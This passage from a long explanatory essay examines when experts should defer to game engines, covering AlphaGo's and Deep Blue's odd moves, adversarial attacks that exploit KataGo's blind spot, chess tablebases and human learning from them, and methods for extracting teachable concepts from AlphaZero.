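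Now suppose AlphaGo is ahead, with an 80% chance of winning, and the threat again lowers that chance by two percentage points if answered but raises it to 95% if ignored. The search would have to use almost 12% of its simulations on bad replies before the threat looked attractive, because AlphaGo would gain much less from the opponent's blunder. This is one reason the same program can play well when it is winning and absurdly when it is losing. Kierulf worked outside DeepMind, so his account is an informed guess, but Go players can check its explanation of why the moves were bad by answering the threats on the board.

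### The mistake in the fifth game

AlphaGo also made an early error in the fifth game, but this time it won. It was playing White, and the error came in the lower right corner between moves 48 and 58. Redmond thought move 48 looked like a mistake and suspected that AlphaGo had missed the tombstone squeeze, a tesuji, or clever local tactic. Human players learn to recognise the pattern, but the sequence is long and hard to calculate from scratch. AlphaGo's moves there lost points and wasted ko threats, the forcing moves a player needs in a fight where each side could keep recapturing a stone.

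Hassabis's descriptions of this error don't match. He wrote in his post that the early move looked like a mistake "but could have been a creative and effective new move". On the same day, Fortune (2016) quoted a tweet in which he celebrated AlphaGo's comeback from "the initial big mistake". During the game he had tweeted that the program didn't know a known tesuji. At the press conference, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match*, he said that the commentators had called the move a mistake and that AlphaGo had caught up.

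The post gives no variation or evaluation to support the more favorable reading of AlphaGo's play in the corner. Experts had mistaken a good move for an error five days earlier, and Google may have wanted to avoid repeating that mistake. Anyone can check the case against the corner play by going through the sequence and comparing what White gets with what White had before. AlphaGo won when Lee resigned after 280 moves, so someone who judged only by the result would have counted the error as another creative move.

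### A random move by Deep Blue

Kasparov was winning the first game of his 1997 match against Deep Blue. After his 44th move, he had two pawns side by side, each two squares from becoming a queen. Deep Blue replied by moving a rook to d1, according to the score in the Chess Programming Wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and the game ended.

Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's engineers, told Foo (2014), in the radio programme *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, but a bug made it switch to a random one at the last second. The forum thread with Hyatt quotes a fuller account from *Behind Deep Blue*, by the machine's chief designer, Feng-hsiung Hsu. Deep Blue had intended to play the rook to f5. The bug, which involved how the program managed its time, had earlier made a smaller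 version of the machine throw away a pawn in a training match against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. One of Hsu's colleagues fixed it on the night after Kasparov's win.

Two members of the team have described the bug, so it seems well established. Its effect on Kasparov is much less certain. The statistician Nate Silver argued in a 2012 book that the move shook Kasparov's confidence. In the version quoted by Andy Boyd of the University of Houston, Kasparov decided that such counterintuitive play "must be a sign of superior intelligence". Campbell told Foo he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night looking for the logic in the move. But Kasparov's aide, Mig Greengard, asked Kasparov about the theory and reported that he called it ridiculous and said the move had not influenced his later play.

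The bug occurred in the first game, and the moves Kasparov complained about in the second were sound, although TIME suggests that the surprising move that upset him in the second game may have resulted from the bug.

There is a better-documented example of someone attributing the random move to a deep search. Hyatt had been writing chess programs for decades and had read Hsu's book in manuscript, but when the bug story came up in the forum thread about fifteen years after the match, he called it nonsense. According to another participant, he also argued that the rook move might have been the best Deep Blue could find, which would have meant that it was searching incredibly deep. He accepted that there had been a bug after someone quoted the book.

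### A blind spot in superhuman Go engines

The bad moves in the cases so far at least looked odd. KataGo has a weakness that is harder to notice, because its evaluation looks fine until it is too late. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes a second program, the adversary, trained only to beat KataGo. The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but it beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges whether a certain kind of large group of stones is safe.

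KataGo lost 97% of its games to the adversary when using 4,096 simulations per move, far more than it needs to play at a superhuman level. Increasing this to 10 million, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, reduced its losses to 72% of 50 games. For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 99%. It often detected the danger only one move before the adversary captured the group.

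One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to do the same without a computer's help. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, once after giving it a nine-stone head start. Other people have since beaten several more superhuman engines this way. A second engine can have the same weakness, so using one to check KataGo's evaluation may not help.

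In response, KataGo's developers began in December 2022 to start a small share of its training games from the kind of position that had caused problems. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but it began winning again after the researchers trained it further. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested later versions of KataGo and tried stronger defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). For one defence, they ran nine rounds of training the adversary to find a new way to win and training KataGo against it.

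| Version of KataGo | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no special training | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no special training | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, after defensive training | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023, more defensive training | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024, more defensive training | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The rows are not a controlled comparison, since the researchers used different adversaries and trained them for different amounts of time. But in every row, an adversary trained with a fraction of the compute used to train KataGo beat it in a large share of games. Tseng and colleagues also found the weakness in an engine with a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, so they suspect that self-play is the cause. An engine that plays only against copies of itself may not learn to handle a threat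 if those copies never create it.

People can easily learn to handle these positions. A person who has understood the idea recognises all the small variations on the problem, while the engine treats each one as new. An amateur who had seen one such game would have been right to object that KataGo's group was in danger, even though KataGo put its chance of winning at 99%.

The weakness is little evidence that KataGo is unreliable in ordinary play. Professionals and amateurs had used the engine since 2019, and the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. A player who analyses a normal game with KataGo will rarely meet such a position. But KataGo's record came from games in which nobody was trying to produce one, so it doesn't show how reliable the engine is against an opponent who is trying.

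### When is it reasonable to defer to a surprising move?

When an expert thinks an engine's move is wrong, either the engine has made an error or the expert has failed to recognise a good move. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the move is good, based on three rates: how often the engine makes errors (e), how often its good moves look wrong to the expert (a), and how often its errors look wrong to the expert (b).

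P(good, given that it looks wrong) = (1 − e)·a / [(1 − e)·a + e·b]

Suppose a strong engine errs on 1% of its moves, and that 2% of its good moves and half of its errors look wrong to an expert. Out of 10,000 moves, 9,900 are good, and 198 of those look wrong. The other 100 are errors, and 50 of those look wrong. The expert objects to 248 moves, and 198 of them, or about 80%, are good.

The expert's judgement is still useful here, because 20% of the moves the expert objects to are errors, compared with 1% of all the engine's moves. But overruling the engine because of the objection alone would be a mistake, since the other 80% of those moves are not errors. The table varies the assumptions, which are again illustrative.

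| Situation | Engine's error rate (e) | Good moves that look wrong (a) | Errors that look wrong (b) | Chance that an odd-looking move is good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong engine | 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| Strong engine | 1% | 2% | 50% | 80% |
| Weaker engine | 5% | 2% | 50% | 43% |
| Strong engine, expert familiar with its style | 1% | 0.5% | 50% | 50% |
| Strong engine in its blind spot | 50% | 2% | 50% | 4% |

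As experts learn from an engine, fewer of its good moves surprise them, so a move that still looks wrong is more likely to be an error (fourth row). Someone who has studied thousands of KataGo's games has more reason to trust their own objection to a move than Redmond had in 2016.

In the last row the engine is exactly as strong as in the second, but the opponent has led it into positions where half its moves are errors. The relevant error rate is the rate for the kind of position on the board, and an evaluator usually doesn't know that rate. An overall record gives the average over the positions that happened to come up, but an opponent looking for weaknesses will not choose positions at random.

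Checking the move with a second engine helps if the two engines make different errors. In the 80% example, if the second engine can refute 80% of the first engine's errors and wrongly "refutes" 5% of its good moves, the chance that the move is good rises to 95% when it finds no refutation and falls to 20% when it finds one. But if the second engine shares most of the first one's blind spots and catches only 10% of the errors, finding no refutation raises the chance from 80% to only 81%. Two engines trained by self-play may share blind spots in this way, so their agreement may be only weak evidence that the move is good.

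A specific reply that seems to win for the opponent is much stronger evidence of a mistake than the objection that "nobody plays there", because good moves rarely have such a reply. Anyone who could show the reply to AlphaGo's threat at move 87 did not need to defer to AlphaGo's record.

Kasparov gave Deep Blue too much credit at the end of his second game against it. After the sound moves that had so impressed him, Deep Blue put its king on the wrong square at move 44, and Kasparov resigned one move later. According to analysis in ChessBase's *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, Kasparov, playing Black, could have drawn from the final position by moving his queen to e3 and then checking White's king indefinitely. Greengard told Foo that Kasparov would have tried this line against a human, but assumed that the computer would never have allowed it.

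After seeing Deep Blue play a few excellent moves, Kasparov treated its error rate as close to zero. He also had nothing to gain by deferring to it, because a player who is about to resign loses nothing by first playing the queen move and seeing whether the machine can answer it.

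## What happened when experts studied endgames that computers had solved completely?

When Kasparov resigned, he couldn't be sure that Deep Blue's position was winning. In an endgame with few enough pieces, players can now use an endgame tablebase to check whether a position is winning. A winning move in a tablebase can't be a blunder, however strange it looks, so an expert studying it only has to work out why it is good.

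### Working backwards from checkmate

A program builds a tablebase backwards. Take king and queen against king, with White having the queen:

1. The program lists every checkmate. In one, the black king is on b8, the white queen on b7 and the white king on c6. In another, the black king is on d8, the queen on d7 and the white king again on c6.
2. It takes back White's last move. The queen could have come from h7 in both cases, so both of those earlier positions are wins in one move.
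3. It looks for positions where Black is to move and every legal move leads to a known win for White. With the black king on c8, the white king on c6 and the queen on h7, Black can only go to b8 or d8. Both allow immediate mate, so Black is lost here too.
4. It takes back another White move. If the white king came from d5, then the position with the king on d5 is a win in two moves, starting with king to c6.

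The program repeats the last two steps until it finds no new wins. It does the same for Black in endings where Black can win, and every remaining position is a draw. If W is the number of moves White needs when it is White's turn, and B is the number when it is Black's turn, then

W(p) = 1 + min B(q)  and  B(p) = max W(q)

where q stands for the positions one move away from p, and B is 0 at checkmate. White needs only one good move, but Black is lost only if every move fails.

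The ending of king and queen against king has fewer than 40,000 positions, and each additional piece multiplies the number by about 60. Since 2018, complete tablebases have covered all endings with up to seven pieces, including the kings, for a total of about 424 trillion positions.

This procedure gives exact results, not estimates, unless the program has a bug. Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, knew of only one way to validate such a database, which was to build another from scratch and compare the two. Programmers can also check that each entry agrees with the entries for positions one move away.

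The results also depend on the rules the programmers chose. Tablebases leave out castling, for example. The composer Erik Pogosyants wrote a puzzle that ends with White castling into checkmate, so when someone checked it, the tablebase showed a different win instead of his. Many tablebases also leave out the fifty-move rule, which lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move.

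### Browne's two games against Belle

Players had known since the 18th century that a queen beats a rook, and Edward Freeborough edited a 130-page book on the ending in 1895, but players thought the win was easier than it is. In the newspaper column *Mark Rubery Chess*, Rubery writes that it can seem easy in tournaments because the defender usually doesn't know how to make it hard.

In 1978 the American grandmaster Walter Browne played a queen-versus-rook endgame against Belle, a chess machine built by Ken Thompson and Joe Condon of Bell Labs. Browne had the queen, and Belle defended with the rook using a tablebase. The starting position was among the hardest, in which perfect play needs 31 moves to win the rook or give mate, so the fifty-move rule gave Browne 19 moves to spare. After 45 moves he saw that he wouldn't win in time and conceded a draw.

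Browne studied the ending and played again later that month from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the 50th move, the last one he was allowed. DavidMMIX points out in *Browne v Belle* that he used repeated zugzwang over the last 16 moves to win. In zugzwang, the defender would be safe if he could pass but has to make a damaging move.

So an expert could learn within weeks to beat a perfect defence, at least in a four-piece ending. We can't tell from one win, from a different starting position, how much Browne had improved or whether he could have done it again.

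Part of the difficulty is that some of the best defensive moves break the sensible rule of keeping the rook near its king. A rook that leaves its king usually falls to a fork, a queen move that checks the king and attacks the rook at the same time. But the toughest defences often put the rook on a distant square where no fork works, and an attacker used to human opponents may rarely have faced such defences.

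### Roycroft and the two bishops

The books had underestimated the difficulty of queen against rook, but they were wrong about the result of two bishops against a knight. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had proposed a fortress for the defender, with the knight next to a corner square and the king beside it. Players assumed the ending was generally a draw. Thompson computed it at the suggestion of John Roycroft, a British endgame specialist who edited the magazine *EG*, which published the result in 1983. The bishops win from all but a few positions, though the win can take 66 moves.

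Roycroft then made himself the subject of an experiment at the Turing Institute in Glasgow, where Donald Michie was chief scientist. Roycroft was a strong player but not a master. He had already learned rook against knight well enough to play it without error in an earlier test. He chose the bishop ending because he thought it too complex for a specialist to master without help.

From October 1984 he studied the endgame with any aid he liked, except that he could see only 12 sample lines from the database. He then played against the database. In the second part of the experiment, he could consult the database as much as he wanted before the researchers measured his play again. For any position, it showed him the best moves and the number of moves remaining, but not the reasons behind them.

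Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he couldn't master the whole ending but achieved "at least partial mastery". His description of one of the longest wins gives some idea of where his understanding stopped:

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | White frees a trapped king or bishop | 12 moves |
| 2 | White forces Black out of the centre, and Black sets up the 1851 fortress | 14 moves |
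| 3 | White breaks the fortress so that Black can't rebuild it in any corner | 8 moves |
| 4 | White drives the king to the edge, near a corner, with the knight beside it | More than 20 moves |
| 5 | White wins the knight | 12 moves |

Roycroft could give White a precise target for the third phase, because only four positions force the king out of the fortress for good. He described the fourth phase as fluid and difficult, with moments of "excruciating slowness and mystery". A player who reads this knows what White must achieve in the fourth phase, but not how. *EG* later published more detailed descriptions, which Roycroft credited to long work with the database.

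### Thirteen masters and a 71-move win

The researchers next tried an ending they considered even harder, queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent a perfectly played win of 71 moves to 13 chess masters and analysts, including the grandmasters John Nunn, Jon Speelman and Jan Timman, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three people replied, and none wanted to be named. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the complexity of the problem had awed the others, but some may have been too busy to reply.

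One respondent found no phases in the play. He listed some features, such as the queen's sudden moves to distant squares, and ended by asking how White would win if Black defended differently at moves 33 and 34. The other two divided the win into phases, but in different places. One put the boundaries at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the other at moves 10 and 43. Two strong analysts would probably have agreed more closely if the win had natural stages.

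The respondent with the boundaries at 5, 24 and 60 doubted his own phases, asking "but are they really there?" He recognised many short manoeuvres, all of which players already knew, but he could see no rule for putting them in the right order and suspected there wasn't one. He still thought teachers should devise patterns, "real or imaginary", in enough detail for a player to win. He thought the most important thing learned from the computer was that the ending is a win except in one known type of drawing position. Someone who knows that will try to win instead of agreeing to a draw.

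The masters had only one line of play to work from, and even a simple method would be hard to infer from a single example. But they had been told that both sides played perfectly, so their difficulty didn't come from doubting the moves.

### Wins of several hundred moves

In 1991 Lewis Stiller reported on endings with six pieces. In one position with rook and knight against two knights, White needs 243 moves to force a winning capture and 262 to give mate. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch chess writer, found it eerie to play through such moves. "It's like being revealed the Meaning of Life, but it's in Estonian," he wrote. He said that every move was correct, but that a grandmaster understood them no better than a beginner.

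Krabbé was probably exaggerating about the grandmaster, since the masters who answered Roycroft could at least recognise short pieces of the 71-move win. But later programs found much longer wins. Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a 545-move win in 2006, and the longest with seven pieces, found in 2012, takes 549 moves. In 2021 Bourzutschky found an eight-piece position that needs 584 moves just to reach a decisive capture, promotion or mate.

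Chess organisations acted on results like these without waiting for anyone to explain them. In 1988 the international federation, FIDE, extended the fifty-move limit to 75 for six endings, including the two Roycroft worked on, because tablebases had shown that some wins took more than 50 moves. It restored the old limit in 1992 but didn't dispute the wins. Since 2014, the international correspondence chess federation has let players claim a win or a draw based on a tablebase.

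The officials could do this because they only needed to know whether a position was won, and they had good reason to trust how the tables were made. Mathematicians can accept a computer-checked proof for similar reasons. A player needs more than the result, because he has to find the next move without the table.

### Nunn's usable rules

Nunn, who was on Roycroft's list, later wrote three books based on tablebases. For queen against rook, he reduced the win to a few stages. White first brings up the king and drives Black's king towards an edge. Black can then try to defend with the rook on the fourth rank from that edge, but White forces it back to the third rank and then the second. White finally aims for a position that Philidor published in 1777. There, if it is Black's turn, the rook has to move away from its king, and White wins it with a series of checks.

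Nunn thinks a strong player can work out how to break the second-rank defence during a game, but must learn beforehand how to break the harder third-rank defence. Knowing how to win two positions is enough. In the harder one, White moves the queen away from a square where it seems to dominate the board. The move leaves the rook with no safe square on the third rank, although it looks like a step backwards. The black king therefore has to move, and the queen then gives check from the other side and forces the rook back.

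That explanation is short, and a reader can check it against the tablebase and reuse it when the same pattern comes up. It can be short partly because it doesn't reproduce perfect play. A slightly longer win is often easier to remember if it follows a system.

Even good rules don't guarantee a win at the board. In 2006 the Russian grandmaster Alexander Morozevich had the queen against Dmitry Jakovenko's rook. On move 111 he moved his king to a square that let Jakovenko offer the rook with check three times in a row. When Morozevich took it, Jakovenko had no legal move, and the game was drawn by stalemate. We don't know whether Morozevich had studied Nunn's method, so the game is better evidence of how hard the ending is than of how well the rules work.

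Some tablebases may contain no rules that people could learn, despite Nunn's success with queen against rook. Winning that ending takes at most 31 moves with perfect play, while a 262-move win may have no summary short enough for a person to use.

### Michie's test of whether a machine can teach

Michie wanted programs that could do the teaching themselves. In 1988 he proposed three criteria for machine learning, which *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) describes as increasingly demanding:

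- **Weak:** the program's predictions improve as it gets more data.
- **Strong:** it also states what it has learned in symbolic form, such as explicit rules.
- **Ultra-strong:** it also teaches those rules to people, who then perform better than people who studied only the data.

By this standard, Plaat writes, AlphaGo reaches only the weak level.

Michie's own group had made a modest start with CIGOL, a program by Stephen Muggleton. Michie and Hayes-Michie reproduce a session in which the user gave CIGOL two illegal chess positions with the kings diagonally next to each other. CIGOL first proposed a rule that was too broad, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation that linked 4 with 5 and 5 with 6, and prompted the user for a name. The user typed "adjacent". The relation was useful, but the user had to supply its meaning, and any chess player already knew the idea.

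Thirty years later, Muggleton and colleagues made the ultra-strong criterion measurable. According to *Survey of explainable machine learning with visual and granular methods beyond quasi-explanations* (2020), they defined a rule's comprehensibility as the average accuracy with which people apply it to new, randomly chosen cases after studying it briefly and without looking at it again. The last condition matters because someone who could keep consulting a tablebase would play perfectly without understanding anything. Comprehensibility is also defined for a particular group of people, so a rule may be comprehensible to grandmasters but not to beginners.

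The benefit of an explanation is then

E = accuracy after studying the explanation − accuracy after studying only the examples

and the ultra-strong criterion requires E to be positive. In the 2018 experiment it was. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) reports that participants couldn't reliably work out a relational concept (one defined by how things are related to each other) from examples alone, but could apply a definition that a program had learned to cases they hadn't seen.

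Machine-learned explanations can also make people perform worse. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), Ai, Muggleton and others taught people simple two-player games using rules that a program had learned. Compared with people who learned by themselves, those taught this way did significantly better when the rules fitted what the researchers call a cognitive window, and significantly worse when they didn't.

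The window depends on how hard a rule is to learn and to apply. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) conjectures that an explanation does harm when learning it requires searching through more possible rules than working memory can handle. A rule can also be too hard to apply. Suppose a perfect rule has 20 steps, a person gets each step right 97% of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The person will be right only about 54% of the time (0.97²⁰), so the rule would hurt someone who would have scored 60% without help. A three-step rule of thumb that is correct in 85% of positions would give about 78% (0.85 × 0.97³).

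Fluent language may not solve this problem. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) found that explanations written by large language models were not yet good enough to teach people an active learning strategy, a way of choosing what to ask about next. Newer models may do better, but their explanations would also need to be tested on whether people learn from them.

None of the chess cases fully tests Michie's criterion. Roycroft's experiment comes closest to measuring what an expert can learn from the data alone, but in Nunn's case a person did the explaining. A proper test would give some players Nunn's chapter and others the same number of hours with the tablebase, then have both groups play the queen against a perfect defence. The later attempt to teach AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters needs a similar comparison, because strong players can learn a lot from good examples without any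 explanation.

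## How can a new concept be extracted from AlphaZero?

A tablebase shows which moves are best, but AlphaZero's network contains only numbers, so anyone who wants to teach one of its ideas must first find it in those numbers. Since 2021 researchers have had a workable way to look for ideas that people already have. Looking for new ones takes a different method, and its success is harder to judge.

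### Finding concepts that people already have

When AlphaZero's network receives a position, each layer turns the previous layer's numbers into a new list of numbers, called its activations. In the main part of the network, each list has 16,384 entries, or 256 for each square of the board. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues tried to read familiar chess ideas from these lists.

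They treated a concept as a function that gives each position a number. A simple one is 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. They took more complicated ones, such as king safety, from the code of Stockfish 8, and wrote another 116 themselves. For each concept they trained a linear probe, which predicts the concept's value from the activations z of one layer:

prediction = w · z + b

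The dot product w · z multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. For yes-or-no concepts, the probe converts this sum into a probability. The researchers fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and tested the probe on positions not used in the fitting. They scored most probes by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.

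A probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation reached an r² above 0.75, although AlphaZero had learned only from games against itself. Other probes could detect whether the opponent was threatening checkmate. A second training run of AlphaZero gave very similar results. Some concepts, including several about pawns, were hard or impossible to predict from any layer.

A probe can succeed even if AlphaZero doesn't use the concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that the network may contain a different concept that usually accompanies the human one, and probing can't distinguish the two.

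Probing also can't find a concept that people lack, because someone has to supply the concept's value for every training position. At most, the probe's errors can hint at a difference. McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where their probe for Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In 12 of these, the prediction was too favourable to White, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can ignore such captures because Stockfish's search plays them out first, while AlphaZero's network has to take some account of them. The errors were meaningful, but a person who already knew about queen captures had to recognise what the 12 positions had in common.

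The 2022 journal version, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, also reports a method that splits the activations into recurring patterns without human labels. Several of the patterns made sense to people. An unfamiliar pattern would be harder to interpret, because the method doesn't show what a pattern is good for.

### Comparing the line AlphaZero chose with the lines it rejected

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, several of whom had also worked on the probing study, replaced the human labels with AlphaZero's preferences. They published a revised version in a journal as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

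"Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap" defines a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning that it helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. The paper looks for concepts that motivate a plan, and a plan shows only over several positions. It compares this to a car, which can be on a highway at a single moment but can accelerate only over time.

The search for a concept has four steps:

1. **Select positions.** The researchers had AlphaZero play 1,308 games against itself from different openings. They kept the 3,974 positions where the final policy network and an earlier version, 75 Elo points weaker, preferred different moves. AlphaZero presumably learned something relevant to these positions late in its training.
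2. **Find two lines of play.** They run AlphaZero's tree search on the position and take the line it prefers, usually five or ten moves deep, counting each side's moves separately. They also take a line that the search explored and rejected. The rejected line must be clearly worse in estimated value or in number of visits, since otherwise the choice between the two may have been arbitrary.
3. **Record the activations.** They put every position on both lines through the network. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations of one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ the activations after t moves of the rejected line.
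4. **Find a vector that separates the lines.** They look for a concept vector v whose dot product with the activations is at least as high on the chosen line as on the rejected line, at every depth.

(The preprint says that a 75-point advantage gives an expected score of 0.68, but the standard Elo formula gives 0.61.)

Many vectors can meet the condition in step 4, so the researchers choose the one with the smallest L1 norm, which is the sum of the absolute values of its entries:

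minimise |v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|

subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every depth t

Minimising this sum tends to make most entries exactly zero. The researchers use it to keep irrelevant information out of the concept.

As printed, the problem has a useless solution in which every entry of v is zero. Both sides of each inequality are then zero, and the norm is as small as it can be. A working version needs a margin, such as requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 point higher. The size of the margin doesn't matter, because doubling it just doubles v.

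### A worked example

Suppose a layer has three neurons instead of 16,384, and the two lines are two moves deep. The activations are invented.

| Depth | Chosen line (z⁺) | Rejected line (z⁻) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (5, 3, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (4, 2, 0) |
| 2 | (2, 4, 2) | (3, 2, 1) | (−1, 2, 1) |

With a margin of 1, the vector must satisfy

4v₁ + 2v₂ ≥ 1

−v₁ + 2v₂ + v₃ ≥ 1

If we had only the first inequality, the solution with the smallest norm would be v = (0.25, 0, 0), because the first neuron differs most between the lines at depth 1. But at depth 2 that neuron is less active on the chosen line, so this vector fails the second inequality. The solution to both with the smallest norm is v = (0, 0.5, 0), whose norm is 0.5. The second neuron is more active on the chosen line at both depths, so it is the best candidate for the concept behind AlphaZero's choice.

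The choice of the L1 norm matters because minimising the ordinary length of v would give about (0.03, 0.43, 0.17), which involves all three neurons and would be harder to interpret.

In the real problem, Schut and colleagues also compare the chosen line with rejected lines that branch off later, which adds inequalities and rules out more accidental solutions. Still, there may be only tens of inequalities for 16,384 unknowns, so a solution nearly always exists, and finding a vector is almost no evidence of a concept. The researchers acknowledge that some or many of their vectors represent known ideas or apply to only one position.

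AlphaZero may also choose a line to prevent something, such as the loss of a piece. The researchers reverse the inequalities for this case. But that gives the same vector with the opposite sign, so one can't tell from the mathematics alone whether AlphaZero is seeking more space or avoiding a cramped position. Someone has to look at the positions to decide which description fits.

### Turning a vector into puzzles

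A chess player can't use a list of 16,384 numbers, so the researchers express each concept through prototypes. They take 30,000 positions from AlphaZero's games, run the search on each, and keep those where the vector separates the chosen line from a rejected one at every depth. In the example, a new position with a difference of (3, 1, −2) would pass a one-move test because its dot product with v is 0.5, while one with a difference of (3, −1, 2) would fail because its dot product is −0.5.

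Some positions pass by chance. A random vector gives the chosen line the higher score about half the time, so if the five depths were independent, one position in 32 would pass at all five, or about 940 of the 30,000. The true number is probably higher, because positions a move apart have similar activations. A large set of prototypes therefore doesn't show that a vector represents a concept either.

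In one prototype from the study, White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack the black king, and Schut and colleagues say most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead retreats the queen to c1, from where it can go to c4, and regroups on the other side of the board. According to the researchers, this slow plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage. They describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that any label oversimplifies it.

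The researchers added further checks for the prototypes that grandmasters would see. They had AlphaZero play each position out to confirm its evaluation, and rejected positions where the predicted result changed along the lines shown. They also required the final network and the version 75 Elo points weaker to choose different best moves. They removed trivial positions whose solution was already known, for example from a tablebase.

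The researchers didn't require AlphaZero's move to be much better than the next-best move, because AlphaZero's value estimates are noisy and such a rule would favour short tactical puzzles over strategic ones. As a result, some prototypes have several good answers. The preprint includes a drawn position where AlphaZero moved a rook to d1 and the grandmaster suggested two other moves. The researchers count this puzzle as a shortcoming of their method, because a student can't learn much from one move when others are just as good.

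### Testing whether another network can learn the concept

The teachability filter removes vectors whose prototypes have nothing useful in common. AlphaZero's final network is the teacher. The student is the latest copy saved earlier in training whose preferred move matches the teacher's in fewer than 20% of the concept's test positions. The researchers train the student to imitate the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then measure how often the two networks prefer the same move on the rest.

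The training minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for a move, q is the student's, and the sum runs over all legal moves. It is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher gives two moves 70% and 30% and the student gives them 20% and 80%, the divergence is 0.58.

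A weak student would improve with almost any lessons from a much stronger teacher, so Schut and colleagues train another copy for comparison on random positions from AlphaZero's games, labelled by the same teacher. They report that the student trained on prototypes does better on unseen prototypes than this copy. After 50 passes through a small set, it reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play.

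That comparison makes the prototypes look more efficient than they are, since a student with a strong teacher should learn faster than a program that has to discover everything itself. The comparison with random positions is fairer, but it has a complication. The student trained on prototypes also improved more on random positions, so the prototypes may partly be better training material in general. An illustration with invented scores shows how to separate the two effects:

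| Student trained on | Score on the concept's positions | Score on random positions |
|---|---|---|
| The concept's prototypes | 50% | 42% |
| Random positions | 35% | 33% |

Training on prototypes gives an extra 15 percentage points on the concept and an extra 9 on random positions, so only 6 points of the gain are specific to the concept.

In the published training curves, the student starts as the network after 16,000 training iterations. In the probing study, Stockfish's overall evaluation could barely be read from AlphaZero's activations until after about that point, and many other human concepts began to emerge around 32,000 steps. If the two training runs were similar, the student still lacked a good deal of ordinary chess knowledge. Its improvement shows that it learned something from the prototypes, but that could be something every grandmaster knows.

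The teachability filter removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute this to the rule that the student must agree with the teacher in fewer than 20% of positions. The figure therefore depends on how they chose the student and doesn't mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's ideas are unteachable.

### Testing whether human games contain the concept

Before looking for new concepts, the researchers checked which layers might contain any. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, then did the same with positions from grandmaster games. For each layer, they calculated the rank of the table of activations, which is the number of independent directions in which the positions vary. They used this rank as a rough proxy for the number of concepts.

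| Part of the network | Rank, human games | Rank, AlphaZero's games | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Layer 19 (end of the main body) | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
| Layer 20 (value output) | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Layer 21 (value output) | 86 | 88 | 256 |
| Layer 23 (policy output) | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |

AlphaZero's games have a rank about 5% higher in layer 19 and 3% higher in layer 23, so the researchers searched those two layers.

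The extra 412 directions in layer 19 are not 412 new concepts, and they could simply reflect a wider variety of positions, since AlphaZero's games are longer. Schut and colleagues reply that a wider variety should also raise the rank of the input, which is slightly lower for AlphaZero's games. But equal rank at the input doesn't guarantee equal variety. Suppose the input is a single number x, and the next layer computes x and x². The sets {1} and {1, 2} both have rank 1 at the input. In the next layer, the first set becomes (1, 1), which still has rank 1. The second becomes (1, 1) and (2, 4), which has rank 2, so its greater variety raises the rank only after the network has processed it.

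The novelty filter asks a more specific question about each concept vector. The researchers summarise each set of games by basis vectors, or standard directions from which one can rebuild other vectors by adding multiples of them. They rebuild v as closely as possible from k basis vectors of the human games, do the same with k basis vectors of AlphaZero's games, and subtract the errors:

novelty score = (squared error using human games) − (squared error using AlphaZero's games)

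They keep the concept if the score is positive for every k they try. Using the same k for both sets avoids an automatic advantage for the set with the higher rank. (The printed formula takes the basis vectors from the wrong part of the matrix decomposition. Those vectors have one entry per position, so one can't use them to rebuild a vector with one entry per neuron. This is probably a slip in the notation.)

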